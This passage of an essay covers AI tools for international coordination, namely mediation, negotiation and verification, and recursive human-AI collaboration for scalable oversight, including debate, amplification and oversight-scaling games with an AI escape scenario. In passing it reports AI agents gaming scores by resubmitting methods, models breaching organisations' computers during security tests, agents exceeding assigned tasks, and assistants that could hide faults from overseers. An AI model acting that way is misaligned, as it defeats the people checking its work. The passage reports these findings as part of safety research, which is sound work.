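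Now suppose that inspectors detect cheating with probability *d*, early enough for the other country to drop the limit too, so that both get 1. Cheating on an honest partner then pays, on average,

4(1 − *d*) + *d* = 4 − 3*d*.

This is less than 3 whenever *d* is above one-third, so inspectors could miss nearly two cheats in three and honesty would still pay. If they catch 80%, the table becomes:

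| | B keeps the limit | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0.8, 1.6 |
| A cheats | 1.6, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

Each country now does best by keeping the limit if the other does. A country that is sure its rival will cheat still does slightly better by cheating too, so verification doesn't guarantee cooperation. But cooperation now requires far less trust. Without inspectors, keeping the limit would not have been A's best choice even if it were certain that B would keep it. On these numbers, A should now keep the limit if it thinks there is more than a one-in-eight chance that B will.

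Members of the ozone treaty could detect violations because anyone could measure CFCs in the air. Most kinds of dangerous work leave no such trace. Detection must also come in time to matter, which it may not if a secret lead of a few months is decisive.

### Building the protection before the danger arrives

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *AI Tools for Existential Security* by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt in 2025. The paper proposes speeding up the development of AI applications that reduce existential risk. "Epistemic" applications, such as forecasting and fact-checking tools, would help people see problems coming. Coordination applications would help them negotiate and verify agreements. "Risk-targeted" applications would deal with particular dangers, for instance by stopping people from synthesising pandemic viruses or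 automating research into AI safety.

Companies will build many of these tools eventually, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't expect anyone to speed up an important one by decades. In some cases the gain might be only a few weeks. They argue that even this could matter a great deal, because it can determine whether a protection arrives before the danger it is meant for.

The benefit of speeding up a protective technology depends on how close together it and the threat are expected to arrive. Suppose experts expect software that can design a pandemic virus to arrive at the same time as a system that can block orders for the virus's DNA, and the gap between them follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 months. The system then has a 50% chance of coming first. Bringing it forward by three months raises that to about 60%. If experts expected the system to arrive two years after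 the software, the same three months would raise its chance only from about 2% to 4%.

Developers can get a tool working sooner by collecting examples of good work to train it on, or by writing tests that show whether it is improving. They can also make it easy to use and persuade AI companies to give it computing power. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point out that people can do most of this without anyone else's consent, whereas delaying a dangerous application often requires an agreement among rivals. They think roughly 30% of people working on existential risk should already be making such tools a focus.

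One objection is that the work could speed up AI in general, including the dangerous parts. This seems a minor worry for DNA screening, which has few other uses, but a more serious one for systems that plan, persuade or do research.

### The Habermas Machine

The coordination tool with the most evidence behind it is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help groups find common ground. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

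A group of about five people considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately writes a short opinion. A language model drafts many statements that might express what the group has in common, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them. The system holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings and shows the group the leading statements. People rank these themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements, and the group votes again. The process takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never speak to one another.

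Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator on 5,734 people in Britain. In 75 groups, one member, given some training, also wrote a statement as a human mediator and was promised a bonus if the group preferred it to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. This modest lead over amateurs doesn't show that the system would do better than a good diplomat.

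Participants' views also moved closer together. In the three main rounds of testing, the majority's lead over the minority within a group grew by about eight percentage points on average. In the first round, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In another 75 groups, people read one another's opinions without mediation, and agreement did not change.

Mediation therefore seems to have helped, but a human mediator may have done about as well. Views converged by a similar amount in the rounds where participants preferred the human's statement, and *Habermas Machine*, an online account of the research, also concludes that human and AI mediators increased agreement about equally. The system's clearer advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds, while a person takes several minutes.

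The machine gave weight to minority as well as majority opinions. In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statement and 36% in the revised one. Minority critics apparently got more than a proportionate share of the changes.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023. Agreement rose again. There was some evidence that groups moved in the same direction on five of nine questions. Support for easier asylum rules, for example, rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit changed little. The replication is useful, but no independent team appears to have published one.

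Some critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think discussion should be designed to end in consensus. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* (2025) reports that Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suspect participants trusted the system partly because they misunderstood how it worked. People may support a statement that seems to come from an impartial machine when they would not support the same words from a neighbour.

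The system also has no way to check facts, so if five people all wrongly believe that a vaccine is useless, it can write them an excellent statement of that belief.

### From five people to a thousand

Deliberation among five people is of limited use to a country deciding how much pandemic risk to accept. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI mediator would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, then among the ten groups. People could at least check whether their own table's statement was fair, which would be easier than checking one statement against 1,000 opinions.

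Nobody has shown that this works, and minority views could be lost. If 100 of 1,000 participants hold a view and are spread evenly across tables of ten, each table has one of them. If every table's statement leaves the view out, it never reaches the next level. Larger groups don't save participants much effort either. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so their attention remains the limit.

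### When the group needs the right answer

Officials investigating an outbreak need to find the truth as well as agree. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of mediator on a question with a known answer. In the study, 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three candidates for a university job. Everyone knew four facts about each candidate, and each member knew two more that the others didn't. Each member's own facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group could identify the best one only by pooling what its members knew.

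In two-thirds of the groups, an AI system followed the chat and intervened when it judged that this would help. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members or argued for an alternative if the group was agreeing too quickly. It had no access to the candidates' ratings. Groups with the AI system chose correctly 56.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for groups without it. Accuracy was the same whether the system wrote to the whole group or to each member in private.

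These are large gains, but a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with AI help were much more likely to vote unanimously. Part of the improvement may be more agreement rather than better judgement. Córdova and colleagues also compared the AI system with having no facilitator, so a competent human chair might have done as well.

Participants' impressions are a poor substitute for this kind of test. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), where groups allocated money to charities, average satisfaction was the same with an AI facilitator as without one.

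The job task resembles an outbreak in which a hospital, a laboratory and a ministry each hold part of the evidence. It is less like a dispute between governments, because all three members earned a bonus for finding the right answer and had no reason to hide anything.

### Automated negotiation

Negotiators usually have something to hide, such as the worst terms they would accept, so they can fail to reach a deal that would have suited everyone. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how AI systems might prevent this. Each side would explain its priorities to an AI delegate, which would ask about anything unclear. The delegates would then communicate through a neutral system that could use confidential information from both sides without revealing it to either. That system would look for deals both sides would like, and the delegates would bring back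 a proposal and explain its trade-offs. The people in charge could accept it, reject it or ask for something else.

AI tools could search a much wider range of possible agreements. A treaty with ten open issues and three options for each has 59,049 possible versions. People tend to settle issues one at a time and can miss good trades across issues. For example, a country that doesn't much mind having its laboratories inspected might accept frequent inspections in return for access to vaccine technology.

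AI delegates would not remove the temptation to lie, though. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, no voluntary procedure can guarantee a sale whenever both would gain, unless an outsider subsidises it. The problem comes from the parties' incentives, so a better mediator can't remove it. Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes gain by exaggerating to the mediator and hopes for designs in which they seldom do.

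So far, people have tried automated negotiation mainly where little is at stake. In 2021, for instance, Walmart began a trial in which a chatbot negotiated with some of the company's suppliers. Automated arms control negotiation is only a proposal. Forethought says that systems secure enough for it don't exist, and that nobody knows how to make an AI delegate reliably pursue its client's real interests rather than say what the client wants to hear. After the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks, governments would have good reason to let a delegate propose terms but not sign them.

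### Verification that keeps secrets

An inspector who can confirm that a country is keeping a treaty may also learn how its weapons work, which is one reason governments refuse inspections. To get around this problem for nuclear warheads, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed in 2014 sending neutrons through a warhead and counting how many reach each of many detectors on the far side. The pattern of counts would normally reveal the design, so the warhead's owner secretly loads each detector beforehand with enough counts to bring the total for a genuine warhead to, say, 1,000. If 300 neutrons would reach one detector, the owner loads that detector with 700 counts.

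A genuine warhead then produces a total count of about 1,000 in every detector, and the inspector learns only that it is genuine. If someone has removed material and 400 neutrons reach a detector, its total is 1,100. The owner could try to cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspector also tests a known genuine warhead and chooses at random which set of detectors to use on which object. An owner who prepared one set for a fake would have a 50% chance of being caught in each test and a 99.9% chance over ten tests. In 2016 a team at Princeton showed that a version of the method worked on steel and aluminium cubes, though not on actual warheads.

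The method needs a genuine object for comparison, and no such object exists for a laboratory's records or an AI company's training runs. Forethought proposes AI auditors for these cases. Two parties would jointly hire the auditor and agree on the questions it would answer. It would read everything relevant, ask for anything that seemed to be missing, and report its answers and how complete its access had been. The operators would then delete the data. In the Irkutsk case, WHO and Russia could have asked such an auditor whether the plague institute had recorded an accident, without letting foreigners see the institute's research.

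The AI auditor is also still only a proposal. A government could give it forged records, and each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the software. Forethought rates it as harder than most of its other ideas and suggests starting with financial and legal audits.

False accusations could also wreck an agreement. If a yearly inspection had a 5% chance of wrongly finding an honest country in violation, that country would more likely than not be falsely accused within 14 years. A treaty would therefore need a second check, such as a visit by human inspectors, before anyone retaliated.

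### Could better coordination remove most of the danger?

Douglas (2025), in *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, argues that advanced AI could improve people's ability to understand their situation, cooperate and steer institutions enough for society to largely eliminate the existential risks it creates, perhaps permanently. He reasons that almost nobody wants the world to end, so if people destroy it, the cause will be a failure in one of these abilities. Douglas therefore suggests that better collective reasoning might deserve a higher priority than technical alignment (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), because a society that coordinated well could put off building dangerous systems for as long as it needed to.

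The payoff table supports part of this, since both countries lose by cheating and neither wants that outcome. But some conflicts are about values. Douglas acknowledges that some people would accept a substantial risk from AI for a chance of medical advances that could save their families. These people would not prefer a slower pace even if they could trust everyone else.

"Permanently" is also a demanding standard, because even a small annual risk accumulates. If better coordination cut the risk of a human-caused existential catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.02% a year, the risk over a century would fall from about 18% to 2%, but the risk over 10,000 years would still be about 86%. When a reader of the post doubted that any fixed level of competence would be enough, Douglas agreed that the realistic goal was a point from which society could keep solving new problems as they arose.

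The most awkward objection is that people once had similar hopes for the internet. A commenter on *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* wrote that in 1980 the internet would have looked like a far greater force for coordination and sensible decisions than today's language models, but that it turned out not to be great at this. The commenter expects AI to make matters better and worse, and expects activists to influence it about as much as internet activists influenced the internet. Another commenter remembers the early internet as surprisingly cooperative and blames the decline on companies that learned to increase engagement by provoking anger. AI companies could face the same temptation, since a model that flatters its users may be more popular than one that corrects them.

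Douglas replies that the heads of leading AI companies are at least somewhat worried about extinction, whereas the head of a social media company may be content with a product that does harm. He adds that a few people control the most powerful AI systems, and that helping a few decision-makers is easier than improving everyone's judgement. This is a fair point about how quickly the tools could spread, but it also means that their benefits depend on what those few people want to coordinate on.

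### Cartels, threats and permanent rules

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that coordination tools could help small groups take power and keep it. Two companies that secretly agree to fix prices face the same payoffs as the two countries in the table, because each can gain by undercutting the other. The temptation to undercut protects their customers, and an auditor that could prove both companies were keeping the agreement would remove that temptation. People plotting a coup have a similar problem, since any of them might back out or reveal the plot. Public rules about who may use confidential verification, and for what, would help against companies but much less against a government that wrote the rules.

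Tools that make promises believable also make threats believable. A country might threaten to cut off a rival's power grid unless the rival gave up some territory. The rival could ignore the threat if carrying it out would hurt both countries, but would have to take it seriously if the country could hand the decision to software that nobody could overrule. Each side would then have a reason to commit first, and if both did at once, the software would carry out both threats. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt mention this race to extort as a particular danger of commitment tools. A ban on irrevocable threats would itself have to be verified.

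Another worry is that humanity could bind itself to choices before it is wise enough to make them. The Montreal Protocol worked because its members could tighten its weak first targets. If an AI system had enforced the original text and nobody could amend it, countries would have only halved their use of CFCs while the ozone layer continued to thin. But an agreement that is easy to amend gives its members less protection against one another, so the drafters have to decide how difficult to make amendments. One reasonable compromise would be to require members to renew the agreement every ten years, with inspections continuing in the meantime.

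## Recursive human-AI collaboration and the case for it

In recursive collaboration, people use AI systems to build and judge better ones, which then improve the people's own judgement. Some researchers want to develop AI this way in rounds, with people deciding after each one whether to go on, so that they have regular chances to correct mistakes. If this works, people might stay able to evaluate what AI systems produce, because each new system would also make them better evaluators.

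### One round of the loop

Suppose a company has an AI system, A, that its staff have tested and used for long enough to trust with research. The staff and A first set a goal for a successor, B, such as finding errors that A misses in outbreak reports, and agree on which results would count as failure. A then does much of the building, including writing code and preparing training data, while the staff choose between the options it offers.

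Next the staff test B, using tests they design with A's help. A reads far more of B's answers than people could and passes on any that look suspicious. The staff then decide whether to trust B, and for which tasks. If they do, B becomes their assistant in the next round, when they build C. If they don't, they can repair B or go back to A and try something else.

The decision to trust B matters more than an ordinary product approval because B will help to test C. People need to make that decision well even when B is better than they are at the work. Scalable oversight, the research on how to do this, covers methods that let people supervise AI systems on work they could not check unaided. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, attributes the need for them to the cost and difficulty of human evaluation.

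### Amplification, debate and reward models

Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed amplification in 2018, based on the idea that a person who can't answer a hard question may be able to split it into easier ones. Suppose an inspector has to decide whether a high-security laboratory can reopen after an accident. She could ask one copy of an AI assistant whether the air filters passed their tests, another whether the staff had finished their training, and so on. Each copy could split its own question further. Splitting every question into five, three times over, would produce 125 small questions, and the inspector could check some of the answers herself.

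Developers then train a new model to directly give the answer that the inspector and the copies reached together. This training step is called distillation. In the next round, she works with copies of the new model, each of which can do alone what used to take the whole group. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) list the full method as "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*. The method depends on being able to divide hard questions into smaller ones. A laboratory inspection can probably be divided this way, but whether a rival government is bluffing may depend on how all the evidence fits together.

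In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei also proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one. Suppose one system presents a safety argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The judge doesn't have to read them all, because the opponent can point to the wrong step. If the opponent can't find the error at first, it can test a claim halfway through the argument, work out which half contains the error, and repeat the process on that half until, after about ten tests, only one step remains.

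Debate between two AI systems fails if an argument contains an error that neither can find. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The opponent may be right to object but can't show the judge where the error is. Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out conditions under which recursive forms of debate remain reliable despite such arguments, according to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026). This is real progress in theory, though human judges are less dependable than the judges assumed in a mathematical proof.

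In recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a "reward model" to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model can then score many thousands of answers while another AI system is learning. For a task that people can't judge unaided, developers first train AI helpers on easier tasks. An official comparing two pandemic plans, for example, might use one helper to check the hospital figures and another to simulate how the disease would spread. Her choices would train a reward model for planning, and the planner trained with it could help her judge something harder, such as a proposal for a network of vaccine factories.

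### Co-improvement

Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, researchers at Meta, want people to do more in the loop than judge. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), they use "co-improvement" to mean AI research in which people and AI systems improve each other. They contrast it with autonomous self-improvement, in which an AI system would carry out every step of the loop without people.

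Under co-improvement, people and AI systems would choose problems, invent methods, run experiments and analyse errors together. They would also work together on safety, including the values AI systems should follow. Weston and Foerster point out that AI systems became good at coding after developers focused on that skill. They want developers to do the same for research collaboration, by writing benchmarks that measure it and training systems to do better on them.

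They expect co-improvement to be faster than autonomous self-improvement because AI systems can't yet do all of AI research, and people and AI systems are currently good at different things. Past breakthroughs often combined new data with a new method, as when researchers trained the AlexNet image-recognition system on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Finding such combinations took people many failed attempts, and a good AI collaborator could shorten the search. They also expect co-improvement to be safer because people could steer the research at each step, whereas a system improving itself might pursue a badly specified goal.

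Weston and Foerster's position paper contains no experiments, so both claims are predictions. The claim about speed seems likely to weaken with time. They expect AI systems to outpace people in more and more areas, and successful co-improvement to end with a system that can improve itself. If people eventually slow the research down, safety would be a company's only reason to keep them involved, and its competitors might not keep them.

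Zeng and colleagues go further and want people's values to evolve along with those of AI systems, although people would still make the final decisions. People sometimes change their values for good reasons, but if they adjusted their standards to suit the systems they were judging, a bad system could pass.

### When checking keeps up

In a simple model of this loop, each new system is *g* times as capable as the last, and people with a trusted assistant can judge systems up to *m* times as capable as that assistant. If the first trusted system has a capability of 1, the newest system after *n* rounds has a capability of *g*ⁿ. If people rely only on assistants they have been able to judge, the most capable system they can judge has a capability of *m*ⁿ. The ratio of the two is (*g*/*m*)ⁿ, so checking keeps up only if *m* is at least *g*.

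The table uses *g* = 2 and *m* = 1.5.

| Round | Newest system | Best system people can judge | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3-fold |
| 2 | 4 | 2.3 | 1.8-fold |
| 3 | 8 | 3.4 | 2.4-fold |
| 4 | 16 | 5.1 | 3.2-fold |
| 5 | 32 | 7.6 | 4.2-fold |

The shortfall grows because people miss the first target only slightly but then begin the second round with a weaker assistant than they needed. They could avoid this by taking smaller steps, making each system only 1.5 times as capable as the last. Checking would then keep up, and they would pass a capability of 32 in nine rounds instead of five. On this model, a low *m* is a reason to slow down and improve oversight methods, but not necessarily to abandon the loop.

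The model leaves out a great deal. Nobody has a unit for "twice as capable", and a new system may be much better at coding but no better at biology. *m* also depends on the task. It is probably high for mathematical proofs that a computer can check and low for ten-year plans. People could raise it by spending more time on testing, and it could fall if systems became better at hiding their faults. The model also treats judging as all or nothing, when in practice people catch some faults and miss others at any level of capability.

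### How oversight changes with the gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sharp limit with a probability. In its experiments, AI models played four games in which an overseer, the "Guard", tries to stop an opponent, the "Houdini", from getting away with something. In one game, the Guard looks for a fault that the Houdini has hidden in a computer program. In another, the Houdini tries to escape from a fictional AI company. The other two are debate, with the Guard as judge, and Mafia, a party game in which villagers try to identify a secret killer.

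Each model got two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, one for playing the Guard and one for playing the Houdini. If these ratings are *G* and *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins about one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues then calculated how often oversight would succeed if a trusted model checked a slightly stronger one, which then checked one stronger still, until the chain reached the target. When the target was 400 points above the first overseer in *general* ability, the best chain succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the hidden-fault game and 9.4% in the escape game. The debate figure is close to the 50% that a judge would get by guessing at random.

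Adding steps can help a lot or not at all. Suppose that an overseer beats an equally capable opponent ten times in eleven, that each extra point of general ability adds one point to either player's skill, and that the target is 800 points above the overseer. Checking the target directly succeeds 9% of the time, while two smaller steps succeed 25% of the time and four succeed 33%. With eight steps, success falls to 27%, because every check has to work. If the opponent has the advantage when both are equally capable, Engels and colleagues find that a single step is best.

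Developers therefore need to find forms of oversight that favour the overseer from the start. The hidden-fault game favoured the overseer among weaker models, but greater general ability helped the Houdinis more than the Guards, mainly because stronger models more often wrote faults that worked rather than because they hid them better.

These success rates are a poor guide to real AI development. The games were simple, the models are now old, and the models acted deceptively only because they were instructed to. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites an earlier study of weaker models judging stronger ones, which had a similar overall result. Oversight worked in some settings but broke down when the gap between the models became too large. The size of gap at which oversight fails probably differs for every task.

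### Do assisted people judge better?

In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either unaided people or the chatbot alone. This seemed to support scalable oversight. But when Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025), they found that people did worse on questions of factual knowledge when they had longer conversations with the chatbot. They suspect that people often answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's answer, a strategy that works only while people know things that the AI system doesn't.

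Recchia and colleagues therefore chose subjects that few people know, including contract law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers. They first answered alone, then questioned an AI model that they knew was usually right, and could then change their answers. They were right 55% of the time at first and 71% afterwards, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. They moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong, so they had some ability to spot its mistakes, but they would have been right more often if they had always accepted its answer.

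Half of these people first read the model's arguments for both answers, which resembles a debate with one turn per side. They were more accurate when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall.

The second study gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, showed each of them GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, and asked them to research each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to be useful. In both groups, online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, apparently because they gave too much weight to anything that supported it.

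Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also scored 73%. Two of them outscored all 106 people in the main study. This group is too small to show that AI advice is harmful, but GPT-4's help clearly didn't make the main study's participants reliable judges of GPT-4.

Debate has done better in some other experiments, but researchers often compared it with a single AI adviser that argued for a randomly assigned answer and so was wrong half the time. An adviser that argues for the answer it favours is usually right, which makes it much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any method of oversight had beaten such an adviser. In a study with AI judges, debate had no consistent overall advantage over this kind of adviser, but the judges did better with debate when the model they were overseeing was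 wrong.

The people who read both arguments showed the same pattern. That pattern may be more useful for catastrophic risks than it appears from the overall scores, because catching a rare dangerous error can outweigh many needless doubts.

### AI systems that do alignment research

If AI systems help to build their successors, they could also help to make those successors safe. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asks whether such help would let alignment research keep up with the rest of AI development. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reports that AI agents did better than human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduced problems such as political bias and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) with very little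 human help.

A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known problems to reduce, including deception, sycophancy and the invention of facts. For each problem, four agents surveyed earlier research. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying each on a small model for about half an hour, seeing its score and reading one another's results. Another AI system read their code and rejected any method that broke the rules, for example by copying a stronger model's answers.

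The agents knew which tests they had to improve on but never saw the questions. Chen and colleagues also set aside another test for each problem, and the agents' top-scoring method improved the model's result on all ten held-out tests. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' best result came from roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Trying many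 ideas has become cheap, though, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction. This counts against the claim that collaboration is faster, at least for problems where a test can score every attempt. People still chose the ten problems and the tests, so they decided what counted as good behaviour.

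A smaller experiment came closest to a full round of the loop. In it, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, trying more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples and raised the model's score on an automated safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This is impressive for so little data. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing for that same audit, so the score may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere. The two models were also close in general ability, at 156 and 158 on an index that combines many benchmarks, so the experiment provides little evidence about larger steps.

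Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main experiment, or 2.4%. In most of these attempts, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods that the researchers reported as successes came from cheating. The true rate could be higher, since the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, powered the agents and confirmed suspected cheating.

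Testing can also miss problems that nobody thought to test for. After its models breached real organisations' computers during security tests, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed such serious misalignment. It has since added tests for that behaviour. The loop should correct itself in this way, but this correction came after the models had done some harm.

### Research without a score

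Much research has no test that can score each attempt. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of access to the model, and computers for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

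They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had proposed ideas much like the authors' early ones. Their judgement was much worse. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, then presented the negative results as important findings. Each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

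AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections as the human experts but listed the serious ones alongside minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. In this experiment, at least, people were needed more to judge which objections mattered than to find them.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The study didn't test people and agents working together, so it supports only half of the case for co-improvement. It shows that agents still needed help with open-ended research, but not that human help would have made the research good.

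AI companies describe a similar division of labour. In September 2026 OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Anthropic said the same month that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce these figures, so they are rough at best. If they are even close to correct, people are quickly giving up decisions within projects but still choosing which projects to pursue.

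### The strongest case for recursion

People who argue that humans can't keep up with AI usually assume that human capacity stays fixed while AI output grows. The health agency's reviewers fell behind because their capacity did stay fixed. But if their tools improved as quickly as the ones used to write the reports, the reviewers would keep their initial lead and could always read 120 reports for every 100 that arrived. In recursive collaboration, people's ability to evaluate AI systems grows with the systems, because people use each advance to check the next.

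People can also find and remove faults after each round. Suppose every round has a 10% chance of introducing a serious fault into a system that had none. Without correction, the chance of a faulty system after ten rounds is about 65%. If people remove 80% of faults after each round, including any left from earlier rounds, the chance stays at about 2.4%. This assumes that a faulty assistant doesn't make people worse at finding faults, which critics of recursion dispute.

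At each step of the loop, people need to judge only the next system, which is a little better than one they already understand. They don't need to know in advance how to control a system far more intelligent than they are. Permanently handing control to a single AI system would make everything depend on one decision. People who refused all AI help would avoid that risk, but they would have to judge other people's increasingly capable systems with their current abilities.

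A supporter can accept the poor results for assisted judges and still defend the loop. Those experiments tested simple methods, and developers need to know their finding that *m* is low for unfamiliar subjects. The right response is to take smaller steps on those subjects while trying better methods. But this defence works only if developers are willing to reject a successor, because otherwise the tests would not affect what they build. OpenAI's reported decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that companies sometimes do reject one, at least for public release.

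### From AI research to pandemics and nuclear war

Weston and Foerster hope that co-improvement will spread from AI research to other subjects. Pandemic preparedness seems a good candidate. Epidemiologists could use a trusted system to help build a better one for identifying unexplained outbreaks. They could test the new system on past outbreaks whose causes are known, then run it alongside the old one and compare both with laboratory results. If the new system did better, they would use it to find weaknesses in their procedures and to help design its successor.

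Machines have been running part of such a loop for years. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, tested them in a laboratory and revised them based on the results. A later robot, Eve, did similar work in early-stage drug discovery. Both used each experiment to choose the next, but neither built its own successor. King thinks people still have the advantage in practical laboratory knowledge, moral responsibility and recognising important questions.

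He also points out that nature doesn't try to deceive anyone. This gives biologists an advantage over people who have to judge an AI system by its arguments. However persuasively a system recommends a drug, biologists can test whether it stops the virus in a dish of cells, and an independent laboratory can repeat the experiment without trusting the system. Progress would be slower than in software, because cells take time to grow and clinical trials take longer still, but slower rounds would leave people more time to check each step.

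A system that knows enough to design treatments may also be able to help somebody design a pathogen. King warns that automated science could connect an AI system's reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. The staff would therefore have to test in each round what harm a new system could help people do, as well as how useful it was, and they might have to reject a system that was too good at harmful tasks.

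In the nuclear case, this collaboration could improve warning systems while staying well away from launch decisions. Engineers and an AI system might simulate thousands of unusual conditions, such as the sunlight on clouds that apparently caused the false alarm of 1983. They would repair any faults they found, then use what they learned to build an AI system that could find subtler ones. More reliable warnings would make leaders less likely to act on a false alarm.

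However, checking would be much harder than in biology, because there are no real nuclear attacks to test against and a rival government may be trying to deceive the system. Secrecy would also keep out most independent reviewers. A warning system could pass every simulated test and still fail in a situation that neither the engineers nor their AI assistant had planned for. Officers would therefore need a separate source of evidence, as Petrov had with ground radar.

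## The case against recursive collaboration, with replies

Engineers who design a warning system with an AI assistant may overlook the same danger it does. Critics of recursive collaboration think this problem gets worse with each round, because each system helps test the next. They also doubt that people will keep the skills to judge the results, or that companies will keep giving them time to do so.

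### How small errors build up

Suppose each round of the loop has a 98% chance of producing a system without a serious fault. If the rounds are independent, the chance that ten rounds all go right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

In the supporters' example, a new fault also got past the first check in 2% of rounds, but the chance of a faulty system after ten rounds was about 2.4%, compared with 18% in the critics' example. The figures differ only because supporters assume that people still have an 80% chance of finding a missed fault in each later round. Critics fear that people will never find it, because the faulty system is now helping them look. If a faulty assistant cut the chance of finding its own fault to 20% a round, the chance of a faulty system after ten rounds would be about 8%.

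Some of the best-known evidence of accumulating errors comes from training. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that language models trained on text from earlier models, generation after generation, lost rare material first and eventually produced nonsense. Such a loss could make AI systems worse at recognising rare disasters. But other researchers found the same year that models avoided this decline if developers kept the original human text and added the machine text to it.

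Organisations could drift in a similar way, according to *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), a conceptual paper on product development. A team that refines an idea using simulated customers and AI-trained selection criteria might move further from what real customers want, even as its results improve on every internal test. An outbreak monitor could have the same problem if its developers tested it only on outbreaks generated by its predecessor.

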